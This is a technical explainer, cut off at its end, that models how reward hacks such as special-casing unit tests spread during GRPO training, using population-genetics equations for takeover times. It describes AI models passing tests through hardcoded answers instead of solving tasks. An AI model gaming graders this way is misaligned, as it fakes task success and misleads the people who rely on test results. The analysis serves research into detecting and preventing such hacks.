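# How fast rare rewarded behaviors take over under group-relative policy optimization (GRPO)

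## GRPO and the population genetics used to study it

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. It samples several of the model's answers to the same prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely. AI labs use GRPO and its close relatives to improve models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program or a second model can grade the answers.

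GRPO reinforces answers based only on their scores. If one answer in a thousand fools the grader, GRPO reinforces that answer like any other high-scoring one, and over many rounds the trick can spread until most answers use it. Biologists have studied a similar problem since the 1920s. A gene variant that starts in a single organism and gives its carriers slightly more offspring can spread through a whole population, or it can disappear by chance within a few generations. Several papers now use the biologists' mathematics to predict which behaviors training will amplify, and how quickly.

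### Policies, rollouts and a reward hack

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes. It therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy and each answer drawn from it a rollout. A grader gives each rollout a numerical reward. For programming tasks, the grader often runs unit tests, which call the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes the usual scheme, in which code that passes earns 1 and code that fails earns 0.

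Suppose a model must write a function `is_prime`, and the tests run it on 7, 10 and 13. An honest solution checks for divisors. Another solution returns "true" for 7 and 13 and "false" for everything else. It passes all three tests and earns the full reward, but it is wrong about 11. This is a reward hack, a behavior that earns reward without doing the intended task.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, call this kind of hack special casing. They built programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In their simplest illustration, a test requires that 7 *not* be prime, and adding one line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7 satisfies it. The auditing guide in *TestJack* (2026) tells reviewers to look for chains of "if" statements that check for exactly the inputs used in the tests. The coding rubric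 in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a slightly broader definition, which counts any way of passing the tests without solving the task as a hack, including hardcoding. Zhong and colleagues evaluated finished models, so their results show that models produce special-cased code but do not establish that reinforcement learning caused it.

### One GRPO update

A reward of 1 means more on a problem the model almost never solves than on an easy one, so the trainer needs a baseline to compare each reward with. Before GRPO, the standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. That network is typically about as large as the language model itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), replacing the value model's prediction with the average reward of several answers to the same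 question. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question to train a model with 7 billion parameters, and the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The company later used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with the 0/1 rewards described above.

The group size, G, is the number of rollouts that the trainer compares with each other, and is commonly 8 or 16. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often draw far more samples per prompt than PPO runs, because an answer's credit depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

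An update has four steps, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out as sampling, scoring, normalization and update. The trainer draws G rollouts for a prompt. The grader assigns them rewards r₁ to r_G. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rollout's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

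Last, it changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability of answer yᵢ to prompt x, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that raises that probability fastest, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a special-cased solution passes, its variable names and comments get as much credit as its "if" statements.

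Full implementations use clipping, which stops a token from earning more credit once its probability has moved by more than a set ratio. They also add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one training started from.

Take G = 8, and suppose that seven attempts at a hard problem fail while the eighth special-cases the tests and passes. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, about 0.33. The hack gets an advantage of (7/8)/(√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65. Each failure gets −1/√7 ≈ −0.38. An honest pass in place of the hack would have earned the same 2.65. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gives 2.47 and −0.35.)

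Mroueh's general formula for 0/1 rewards gives the same numbers. If a share p of answers pass, each pass gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). Rare failures therefore get large negative advantages, just as rare passes get large positive ones. With seven passes out of eight, the lone failure gets −2.65 and each pass gets 0.38.

The lone success has a large advantage, but it is only one of eight terms in the average, so the update is not necessarily large. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with 0/1 rewards, the update for one prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the average gradient of the passing answers minus that of the failing ones. The standard deviation is 0.33 for one success in eight and peaks at 0.5 when half the answers pass.

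The standard deviation is zero when all the rewards are equal. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero) and the group provides no learning signal. This happens when all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, even if half of them passed by cheating. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for G = 8 on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. Some trainers discard these groups. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection AI removed questions that produce such groups in advance when it trained its model to decline questions it could not answer.

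### Mean-only and leave-one-out baselines

Two common variants skip the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") only subtracts the group mean, so in the example above the success gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean of the *other* rollouts, so the success gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each failure gets 0 − 1/7 ≈ −0.14. Bay and Yearick point out that the mean-only advantages are always (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out ones, here 7/8, so a slightly different learning rate makes the two methods identical.

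Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change because it alters how much each prompt counts. Without the division, the multiplier in Bay and Yearick's result becomes the variance, which is 0.11 for one success in eight and 0.25 for an even split. A prompt with one success in eight therefore carries 44% of the weight of an evenly split prompt without the division, and 66% with it, as in standard GRPO. On Big-Math, very easy and very hard problems contributed 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. This matters for hacks because a trick that passes the tests can increase reward the most on problems that honest attempts almost never solve.

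### A gene variant in a finite population

In a flask filled to its capacity of 1,000 bacteria, a new gene variant carried by one bacterium has a frequency p of 0.001. Biologists often convert frequencies to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which are −6.9 for a frequency of 0.001, 0 for 0.5 and +6.9 for 0.999.

A type's fitness is its rate of reproduction. The replicator equation describes how the shares of several types change when their fitnesses differ:

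dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. The factor pᵢ appears because only carriers produce carriers. The term in brackets makes types with above-average fitness grow and the rest shrink. With two types, the log-odds of one against the other change at a constant rate equal to the difference between their fitnesses, so log-odds are the natural scale for growth. If the variant's fitness is higher by 0.05 per generation, its log-odds rise from −6.9 to 0 in about 138 generations, and its frequency is still only 3% halfway through.

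The equation leaves out chance. The Wright–Fisher model, the standard simple model of a finite population, adds it by making N random draws, with replacement, from each generation to form the next. In the flask, a variant with no effect on fitness has a 37% probability (0.999 to the power 1,000) of leaving no copies in the next generation. A 5% fitness advantage lowers that only to 35%. Biologists call such random change genetic drift, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares it to rare surnames dying out in small villages even though nobody selects against them. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, applied the Wright–Fisher model to text generated by language models and found, in experiments with simple word-sequence models, that finite sampling shrinks the vocabulary.

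A variant has reached fixation when every member of the population carries it. Without new mutations, one variant always reaches fixation eventually. The probability that a neutral variant does so equals its starting frequency, here one in a thousand.

### From gene variants to behaviors

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies population genetics to training by treating pairs of a prompt and an answer as the organisms. An update multiplies each pair's probability by a factor, and these factors average to 1 over the population, much as organisms in a population of constant size leave one descendant each on average. Rad and colleagues instead sort a model's answers into recurring types, treat a type's mean advantage as its fitness, and derive growth equations for GRPO that resemble the replicator equation.

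Reflection AI used the analogy in production. The *Beam Model Technical Report* combines a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning with its selective advantage, g, to forecast whether training will amplify it. The selective advantage is the difference between the behavior's mean reward and that of the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. If special casing always passes and honest attempts at the same problem pass 20% of the time, the mean rewards differ by 0.8. While special casing is rare, the standard deviation is about 0.4, so g is about 2. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, g falls to about 0.5.

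| Population genetics | GRPO training |
|---|---|
| Organism | Rollout |
| Gene variant | A behavior, such as special-casing the tests |
| Frequency | Share of rollouts that show the behavior (p; p0 at the start of training) |
| Fitness | Mean advantage of the rollouts that show the behavior |
| Fitness difference | Selective advantage (g) |
| Generation | One update of the weights |
| Population size | Number of rollouts behind each update (a loose match) |
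| Genetic drift | Sampling drift: random change in frequency because each update sees finitely many rollouts |
| Mutation | Chance variation between rollouts, and new behaviors that weight changes produce |
| Fixation | A frequency close to 1 |

One more quantity belongs with these: the takeover time, the number of updates that a behavior needs to get from p0 to one half.

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, an analysis of reward hacking, the evolutionary biologist Hochberg (2026) finds that reinforcement learning has the three things selection requires: variation among behaviors, differences in reward, and a process that makes better-rewarded behaviors more likely to last. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a model has no genes and does not reproduce. The trainer keeps one set of weights and draws every rollout from it. A variant in the flask is extinct if it misses one round of sampling,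 but when a behavior is missing from one batch of rollouts, its probability only shifts slightly and it can appear in the next batch. Sampling drift in GRPO therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the number of rollouts.

Strictly speaking, behaviors never go extinct. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, and an exponential is never zero. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a softmax mixture of fixed behaviors is trained by gradient ascent on reward, the share of every inferior behavior tends to zero. At any finite time, some of it is left. No behavior's share can therefore reach exactly 1, so "fixation" here means a share close to 1.

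Rad and colleagues show that in their equations, training cannot create a type whose frequency is exactly zero. In practice, a small enough frequency has the same effect, since a behavior with a frequency of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear among a million rollouts. Reflection AI had a mild form of this problem because its model rarely declined to answer questions. Before reinforcement learning, the company trained the model on examples, two thirds of which were refusals to guess, so that the later training would have refusals to reinforce.

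The softmax also affects how fast a rare action spreads. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the replicator equation with softmax gradient flow, the path a policy takes when its logits follow the plain policy gradient. In the gradient flow, the change in an action's logit is multiplied by the action's probability, so a rare action gains log-odds more slowly than the replicator equation predicts.

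All of a model's behaviors share the same weights, and this mismatch with population genetics is the hardest to put into an equation. An update that makes special casing more likely on a problem about primes can also make it more likely on a problem about sorting, and can change habits that had no effect on the reward. Something similar happens in organisms when a harmless or harmful gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, and Soubki and colleagues borrow the term. Hochberg adds that mutation produces variants without regard to what selection favors, whereas a gradient step moves the weights toward higher expected reward. Training can therefore produce a better-rewarded hack as well as spread one that was already there.

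## Theory without sampling noise: how quickly a rewarded behavior grows

Suppose every update used so many rollouts that a behavior with a probability of 0.001 appeared in exactly one rollout per thousand. Its frequency would then follow a smooth curve determined by the update rule. Real groups are small, and a behavior this rare is usually missing from a group of eight, so actual runs scatter around the curve. But the curve still gives the average speed and shows how much a low starting frequency slows growth.

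### The expected change for two types of answer

Suppose a prompt has two types of answer. Answers that special-case the tests always pass and earn a reward of 1, while honest attempts always fail and earn 0. Let p be the frequency of special-casing and z its log-odds. In the simplest model of a policy, z is the only trainable parameter.

Raising z slightly makes the hack more likely and honest attempts less likely. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a hack and −p for an honest attempt. A share p of the rollouts are hacks and a share 1 − p are honest, so averaging the gradients, each weighted by its advantage, gives an expected change in z per update of

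dz/dt = η [p · (1−p) · A_hack − (1−p) · p · A_honest] = η p(1−p) (A_hack − A_honest)

where t counts updates. A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again:

dp/dt = η [p(1−p)]² (A_hack − A_honest)

Rad and colleagues derive their equation for GRPO in this way. The choice of baseline affects only the last bracket, which is the gap between the two advantages.

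With a mean-only baseline, a hack's advantage is 1 − p and an honest attempt's is −p. These differ by 1, so dp/dt = η[p(1−p)]². Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), so the difference becomes 1/√(p(1−p)) and the exponent on p(1−p) falls from 2 to 1.5. For comparison, the replicator equation with a fitness difference of η gives dp/dt = ηp(1−p).

### Takeover times

Integrating each equation from p0 to one half gives the takeover time T:

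- Replicator equation: ηT = log((1−p0)/p0)
- Mean-only baseline: ηT = (1−2p0)/(p0(1−p0)) + 2 log((1−p0)/p0)
- Standard GRPO: ηT = 2(1−2p0)/√(p0(1−p0))

The table gives these times in units of 1/η. With η = 0.1, for instance, an entry of 63 means 630 updates.

| | Replicator equation | Softmax, mean-only baseline | Softmax, standard GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| dp/dt | ηp(1−p) | η[p(1−p)]² | η[p(1−p)]^1.5 |
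| Growth of log-odds per update | η | ηp(1−p) | η√(p(1−p)) |
| Takeover time from p0 = 0.01 | 4.6 | 108 | 19.7 |
| Takeover time from p0 = 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,013 | 63 |
| Takeover time from p0 = 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,017 | 200 |
| Approximation for small p0 | log(1/p0) | 1/p0 | 2/√p0 |

Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns, because anyone who switched methods would also retune the learning rate. A hack that starts ten times rarer needs an extra 2.3/η updates under the replicator equation, about 3.2 times as many updates under standard GRPO, and about ten times as many with a mean-only baseline.

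The curves also differ in shape. After nine tenths of the takeover time, a hack that starts at a frequency of 0.1% has reached 33% under the replicator equation, 8% under standard GRPO and 1% with a mean-only baseline. All three curves are symmetric around 50%, so going from 50% to 99.9% takes as long as going from 0.1% to 50%.

### Why rarity costs a logarithm or a power

Under the replicator equation, a behavior's frequency doubles about every 0.69/η updates while the behavior is rare. Going from a frequency of 0.001 to about one half takes nine doublings, and starting ten times lower adds only a little over three more, so the number of updates needed grows logarithmically as the starting frequency falls.

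Under the policy gradient, early doublings take longer than later ones because only rollouts that show the behavior increase its probability p. With a mean-only baseline, raising p from 0.001 to 0.002 takes about 500/η updates, roughly half of the whole takeover time, and each later doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Standard GRPO reduces this slowdown because it gives a rare success an advantage of about 1/√p. The first doubling then takes about 19/η updates, and each later one takes about 71% as long as the one before.

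*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the sampled answer's logit moves in proportion to one minus its probability. Even without normalization, a hack with probability 0.001 therefore gets 99.9% of the largest possible update to its logit each time it is sampled. It grows slowly because it is sampled, on average, only once in a thousand rollouts.

To follow the replicator equation from samples, a trainer would have to compensate for how rarely the behavior is sampled by dividing each rollout's update by its probability, which here means multiplying by 1,000. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that the softmax policy gradient cancels this correction, while a sampled version of the replicator equation keeps it, which makes its updates noisier.

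Researchers knew about slow starts before GRPO existed. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it is close to the best action after 100 updates. If the best action instead starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy first moves toward the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

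Competition causes part of that delay. Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that once the runner-up dominates, the worst action still keeps the average reward below the runner-up's reward of 0.9. The runner-up then has a positive advantage and nearly all of the probability, so its logit keeps rising faster than the best action's. Their modified update shrinks the contributions of actions with negative advantages, and removes them in its limiting form. They prove that the escape time then depends only logarithmically on the starting ratio between the probabilities of the best action and the dominant one.

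That result does not imply faster growth for a lone hack, however, because the bound also has the combined starting share of all the non-dominant actions in its denominator. With two types of answer, that share is p0 itself, and the modified update gives a rare hack the same slow start as the ordinary policy gradient.

A related delay affects behaviors that start being rewarded partway through training. Hennes and colleagues tested this with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the softmax policy has made tails rare and is slow to bring it back. When they added a third action that always loses, the policy's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of Hedge, an algorithm that follows a step-by-step version of the replicator equation,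 stayed constant. By the same reasoning, if training suppresses a hack before a change to the grader makes it rewarded, its takeover time depends on how rare it has become by then.

### Two equations called "replicator"

Papers on GRPO use the word "replicator" for equations with very different takeover times. Rad and colleagues call GRPO's equation a "replicator-style" flow, although it corresponds to the right-hand column of the table. It has the form of the replicator equation if a type's fitness is defined as its share times its advantage over the average. A rare hack then has low fitness because it is rare, and its log-odds do not grow at a constant rate.

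Barzdukas and colleagues show that, for their mixtures of fixed behaviors, plain gradient ascent gives an equation similar but not identical to the replicator equation. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, gives the replicator equation exactly.

In a January 2026 preprint, Rad and colleagues derive the replicator equation another way, by penalizing each step for moving away from the *current* policy. They call the result "GRPO with KL regularization", but the usual KL penalty in GRPO measures the distance from a fixed reference model and has a different effect (discussed below).

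None of the three curves is exact for a language model, because the derivation leaves out the shared weights. Rad and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis.

### Graders that make mistakes

So far the hack has been the only way to pass. Rad and colleagues consider a grader that makes errors in both directions. It passes a correct answer with a probability called the true-positive rate (TPR) and a wrong answer with a probability called the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference is Youden's index, which statisticians use to rate diagnostic tests:

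J = TPR − FPR

Correct answers earn J more than wrong ones on average. Let p now be the share of wrong answers, and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards at that share. The gap between the advantages is J/σ(p), and the general equation becomes

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · [p(1−p)]²

Every factor except J is positive between p = 0 and p = 1, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If a grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6 and wrong answers decline, even if they make up 99% of the rollouts at the start. If it passes 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.1 and wrong answers take over. At J = 0, the expected change is zero.

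The size of J affects the speed. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise delays the result without changing it, a prediction they also tested in training runs. For J = 0.5 they estimate that training needs about twice as many steps. (A formula in the preprint has the speed proportional to 1/J, which contradicts both this example and the equation above. The conference version leaves the formula out.)

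Training takes twice as many steps only when correct and wrong answers are about equally common, because noise also changes the standard deviation σ(p). Suppose the grader fails a quarter of correct answers and passes a quarter of wrong ones, so that J = 0.5. When half of the answers are wrong, p changes half as fast as it would with a perfect grader. When 1% are wrong, it changes only 11% as fast. Without noise, σ(p) shrinks as either type of answer becomes rare, and dividing by it speeds up the change. Noise keeps σ(p) large. For the same reason, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² if every correct answer passes, but only as 1/t if some fail.

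A positive J does not rule out reward hacking. The equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but special casing arises because some wrong answers are much more likely to pass than others. A grader might pass 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.85, and still pass every special-cased answer. The share of wrong answers could then fall at first while special-cased answers became more common.

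To follow one hack, it is better to compare it directly with everything else the model does on that prompt. The gap between the advantages is then the selective advantage g, and

dz/dt = η g p(1−p)

In the earlier example where honest attempts pass 20% of the time, g stays near 2 however rare the hack is, because the honest passes keep the standard deviation of the reward near 0.4. Starting from 0.001, takeover then takes about 510/η, compared with 63/η when honest attempts never pass. Standard GRPO's milder penalty for rarity therefore depends on the hack being nearly the only way to earn the reward.

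### The learning rate as the unit of time

In all these equations, the learning rate η only multiplies the right-hand side, so doubling it halves every takeover time and leaves the path unchanged. Rad and colleagues note that one can absorb η into the definition of time. This works for small steps, since their derivation drops terms of order η².

Here η measures how far one update moves the log-odds of a behavior. It is not the learning rate from a training script, which measures how far an update moves the network's weights. Mroueh trained a small model with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Using that value as η would give a takeover time from 0.001 of more than 12 million updates.

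Even in the simple model, the unit of time depends on how many logits the policy has. If the hack and the honest answer each have their own logit, an update raises one and lowers the other, so the log-odds move twice as fast as they would with a single logit. This halves the takeover times in the two softmax columns but doesn't change the replicator column.

In practice, one would estimate η from the growth of the behavior, and the estimate depends on which equation one assumes. Suppose a hack goes from 1% to 2% in ten updates. Under the replicator equation, it will reach one half after another 55 updates. Under standard GRPO's equation, with the hack as the only way to pass, it will take 23, and under the mean-only equation, 11. Anyone who expects steady exponential growth will therefore predict the takeover too late if the policy follows one of the softmax equations.

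### Clipping

Trainers often make several updates on one batch of rollouts, and clipping is meant to keep the policy from moving too far before they draw a new batch. It uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. With the common setting of 0.2, a token's advantage stops affecting the update once this ratio rises above 1.2 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if it is negative.

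If a behavior's frequency could grow by a factor of at most 1.2 per batch, a hack at 0.001 would need at least about 34 batches to reach one half, since 1.2^34 is about 492 and the required increase is 500-fold. From 0.0001 it would need about 47. Such a limit would permit exponential growth, so it would have little effect while the hack is rare and growing slowly, and could only slow its growth later.

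The limit is not strict, though. Clipping applies to each token separately, and the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If four uncertain tokens in a special-cased solution each become 1.2 times as likely, the whole solution becomes about 2.07 times as likely. Updates from other tokens and prompts can also push a token's probability past the clipping boundary through the shared weights, because clipping only removes the incentive to go further and does not pull the token back.

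Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, identify two more gaps in clipping. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 when it computes the gradient, so clipping never takes effect. With several updates per batch, the weights can keep moving in the same direction after clipping has set the current gradient to zero, because the optimizer uses a running average of past gradients (momentum).

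Rad and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for small steps, where clipping enters only through terms of order η² and so leaves the growth equations unchanged. A figure such as 34 batches is therefore a rough guide to what a run's designers intended, and a hack can spread faster.

### AdamW and the scale of the reward

The equations assume plain gradient ascent, but most GRPO runs use the optimizer AdamW. For each weight, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

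Fontana and colleagues prove that this makes training insensitive to the overall scale of the rewards. Changing the possible rewards from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 50 and 100 multiplies both the gradients and AdamW's divisor by 100, so the weight updates stay the same. Standard GRPO already removes the scale when it divides by the standard deviation, but with a mean-only baseline, only AdamW removes it.

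There are two exceptions. First, a KL penalty does not grow with the rewards, so larger rewards make it relatively weaker. Second, AdamW adds a small constant to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. PyTorch sets this constant to 10⁻⁸, which rarely matters, but some reinforcement learning code uses 10⁻⁵, which can be comparable in size to the gradients. Fontana and colleagues add that papers often fail to report the constant.

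The result applies when all rewards change by the same factor. Halving the reward for one detected hack changes that hack's selective advantage, and AdamW does not cancel the change.

AdamW could also change how much rarity slows a behavior's growth. If the policy had a single logit and the gradient contained no noise, AdamW would move the logit by nearly the same amount at every update, however small the gradient was. The log-odds would then grow at a nearly constant rate, as in the replicator equation. In a real run, however, each weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from many prompts, and AdamW rescales that sum as a whole, so a rare hack that contributes a thousandth of it before rescaling still contributes a thousandth afterwards.

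### The KL penalty

Clipping is meant to limit how far the policy moves per batch, while a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty limits how far it moves in total. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of the reference model. The trainer subtracts this penalty from the average reward. Rad and colleagues note that more recent work on GRPO often omits it.

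With unnormalized rewards, the best policy under the penalty is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1. If a hack earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, the hack's log-odds are exactly 1/β higher than in the reference model.

A hack at p0 = 0.001 starts with log-odds of −6.9, so it becomes the majority only if 1/β exceeds 6.9, which requires β below about 0.145. Its final frequency is 96% with β = 0.1 and 13% with β = 0.2. Making the hack ten times rarer lowers the threshold only to 0.109. The reward gap affects the threshold more. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, the gap is 0.2, and the threshold for a hack at 0.001 drops to 0.029.

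The normalization in standard GRPO weakens the penalty's hold on rare behaviors. Mroueh treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the trainer computes advantages from the latest policy and then finds the best policy for those advantages under the penalty. If p_ref is the success probability of the reference model, the success probability after round n is

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1−p_ref)/p_ref) · exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1−pₙ₋₁) + ε))))

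where ε is a small constant. When a hack is the only way to pass, the success probability is the hack's frequency. The formula is easier to read in log-odds: each round sets them to the reference model's value plus 1/β divided by the last round's standard deviation. At a frequency of 0.001, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so the gain is more than 30 times what it would be without normalization. With β = 1, a single round takes the hack from 0.001 to almost exactly 1. One round stands for a complete optimization, though, so the number of rounds does not give a takeover time in updates.

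Mroueh proves that if the success probability settles, it settles above p_ref, but it does not always settle. With β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001, the success probability rises from 0.1% to 35%, falls to 0.15%, rises to 14% and falls to 0.18%. While successes are rare, the standard deviation is small, so the next jump is large. After the jump, the standard deviation is much larger, so the gain shrinks and the penalty pulls the policy most of the way back.

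With small gradient steps, the frequency in the two-type model would rise to the lowest value at which the reward and the penalty balance, about 0.9% in this example, rather than jump like this. A hack that starts at 0.1% would then become the majority if β is below about 0.29. This threshold is twice the one for unnormalized rewards because the standard deviation at an even split is 0.5. Rad and colleagues get different balance points because they model the penalty with a replicator-type term. For a rare behavior, the extra factor of p(1−p) that weakens the reward's effect does not weaken this term.

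Mroueh compared the recursion with a real training run of a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The run used G = 16, β = 0.1 and ten updates per batch. Average success on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate went quickly to 1 on some questions and oscillated on others, much as the recursion predicts. It hardly changed on questions where the reference model's measured success rate was zero. However, Mroueh estimated each rate from 50 answers, and a behavior with a true frequency of 0.001 would be absent from a sample that size 95% of the time. The comparison therefore supports the recursion for questions the model already solved fairly often, but it could not detect successes as rare as the hacks considered here.

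## Theory with finite groups: whether a rare behavior is sampled and kept

GRPO can reinforce a hack only after sampling it. The smooth curves shown earlier average over all groups, including the many in which a rare hack never appears. They also assume that each group's standard deviation equals its long-run value, which is far from true when a group has 16 rollouts and the hack appears in one rollout per thousand. Without these two simplifications, standard GRPO loses most of its advantage over the mean-only baseline.

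### How often a rare behavior appears

The probability that at least one of m rollouts shows a behavior is 1 − (1−p)^m. The table applies this to a group of 16 and to a batch of 64 such groups, assuming the behavior is equally frequent on every prompt.

| Frequency p | In a group of 16 | In a batch of 1,024 rollouts | Average number of batches until it first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 64% | 1.6 |
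| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 9.7% | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.016% | 1.0% | 98 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.10% | 977 |

A hack that works on only one prompt has far fewer chances to be sampled. If training makes ten passes over the dataset with G = 16, that prompt gets 160 rollouts, and a hack with probability 0.001 per rollout has a 15% chance of appearing at least once. General tricks, such as special-casing the tests, are therefore much more likely to be sampled than tricks that exploit a single faulty problem.

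### The average update for a finite group

Suppose again that the hack always passes and honest attempts always fail, and let k be the number of hacks in a group. In the one-logit model, the identity that Bay and Yearick proved gives the exact change in the hack's log-odds, which is η·k(G−k)/G² with a mean-only baseline and η·√(k(G−k))/G with standard GRPO. Averaging these changes over k, which has a binomial distribution with mean Gp, gives the average speed.

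The mean-only average is simple. The product k(G−k) counts the ordered pairs of rollouts in which the first is a hack and the second is honest. There are G(G−1) ordered pairs, and each fits this description with probability p(1−p), so

average signal = p(1−p) · (G−1)/G

On average, group size hardly affects the signal. A group of 16 gives 94% of the signal of an unlimited group, and a group of 64 gives 98%.

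The square root in standard GRPO rules out such a short formula, but there is a good approximation for rare hacks. If p is far below 1/G, nearly every group that contains a hack contains exactly one. Such groups occur with a probability of about Gp, and each contributes √(G−1)/G, so

average signal ≈ p√(G−1)

The formula without sampling noise gave √(p(1−p)), which is about 0.032 at p = 0.001. The next table compares it with exact averages. Takeover times are again in units of 1/η.

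| Group size | Advantage of a lone hack | Average signal at p = 0.001 | Takeover time from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.65 | 0.0026 | 387 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 0.0039 | 268 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 0.0078 | 142 |
| Unlimited | 31.6 | 0.032 | 63 |

The shortfall comes from the standard deviation. In a group of 16 with one hack, the measured pass rate is 1/16 even if the true rate is 1/1,000. The trainer therefore divides by a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 0.032, the value at the true rate, and the hack gets the same advantage as if its true rate were 1/16. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyzes the errors in advantages estimated from small groups with mixed rewards, and finds that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it.

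Computing the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G lowers the cap a little further. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the advantage of a lone success under that convention as (G−1)/√G, or 3.75 for a group of 16.

The cap also changes how much a lower starting frequency delays takeover. For a hack that starts below a frequency of 1/G, the takeover time is roughly 1/(p0√(G−1)), so one that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long, just as with a mean-only baseline. From p0 = 0.0001 with groups of 16, takeover takes about 2,600/η, compared with 200/η on the smooth curve. The milder square-root dependence applies only once the hack is common enough to appear in most groups. A hack that starts at 0.001 is still too rare for this during about 260 of its 268 time units, while its frequency is below 1/16.

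Making groups large enough to avoid the cap would be expensive. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs a group of 69 to get 95% of the large-group signal. At 0.1%, the same calculation calls for more than 3,000 rollouts. (Their shortcut formula, 1/(8εp(1−p)) for a shortfall of ε, gives 2,500, but they warn that it is too low for extreme success rates.)

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and samples more until the batch is full. If honest attempts never pass, every group it keeps contains a hack. At G = 16, a hack that starts at a rate of 0.001 then takes over in only about 24/η updates, because each update moves its log-odds by at least 0.24η, however rare it is. At the starting rate, the trainer still draws 63 groups on average to find one it can keep, and discarding doesn't change the total number of groups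 drawn before takeover. In a mixed dataset, DAPO reduces the number of updates by less, because prompts with ordinary passes and failures fill most of the batch.

### Luck before takeoff

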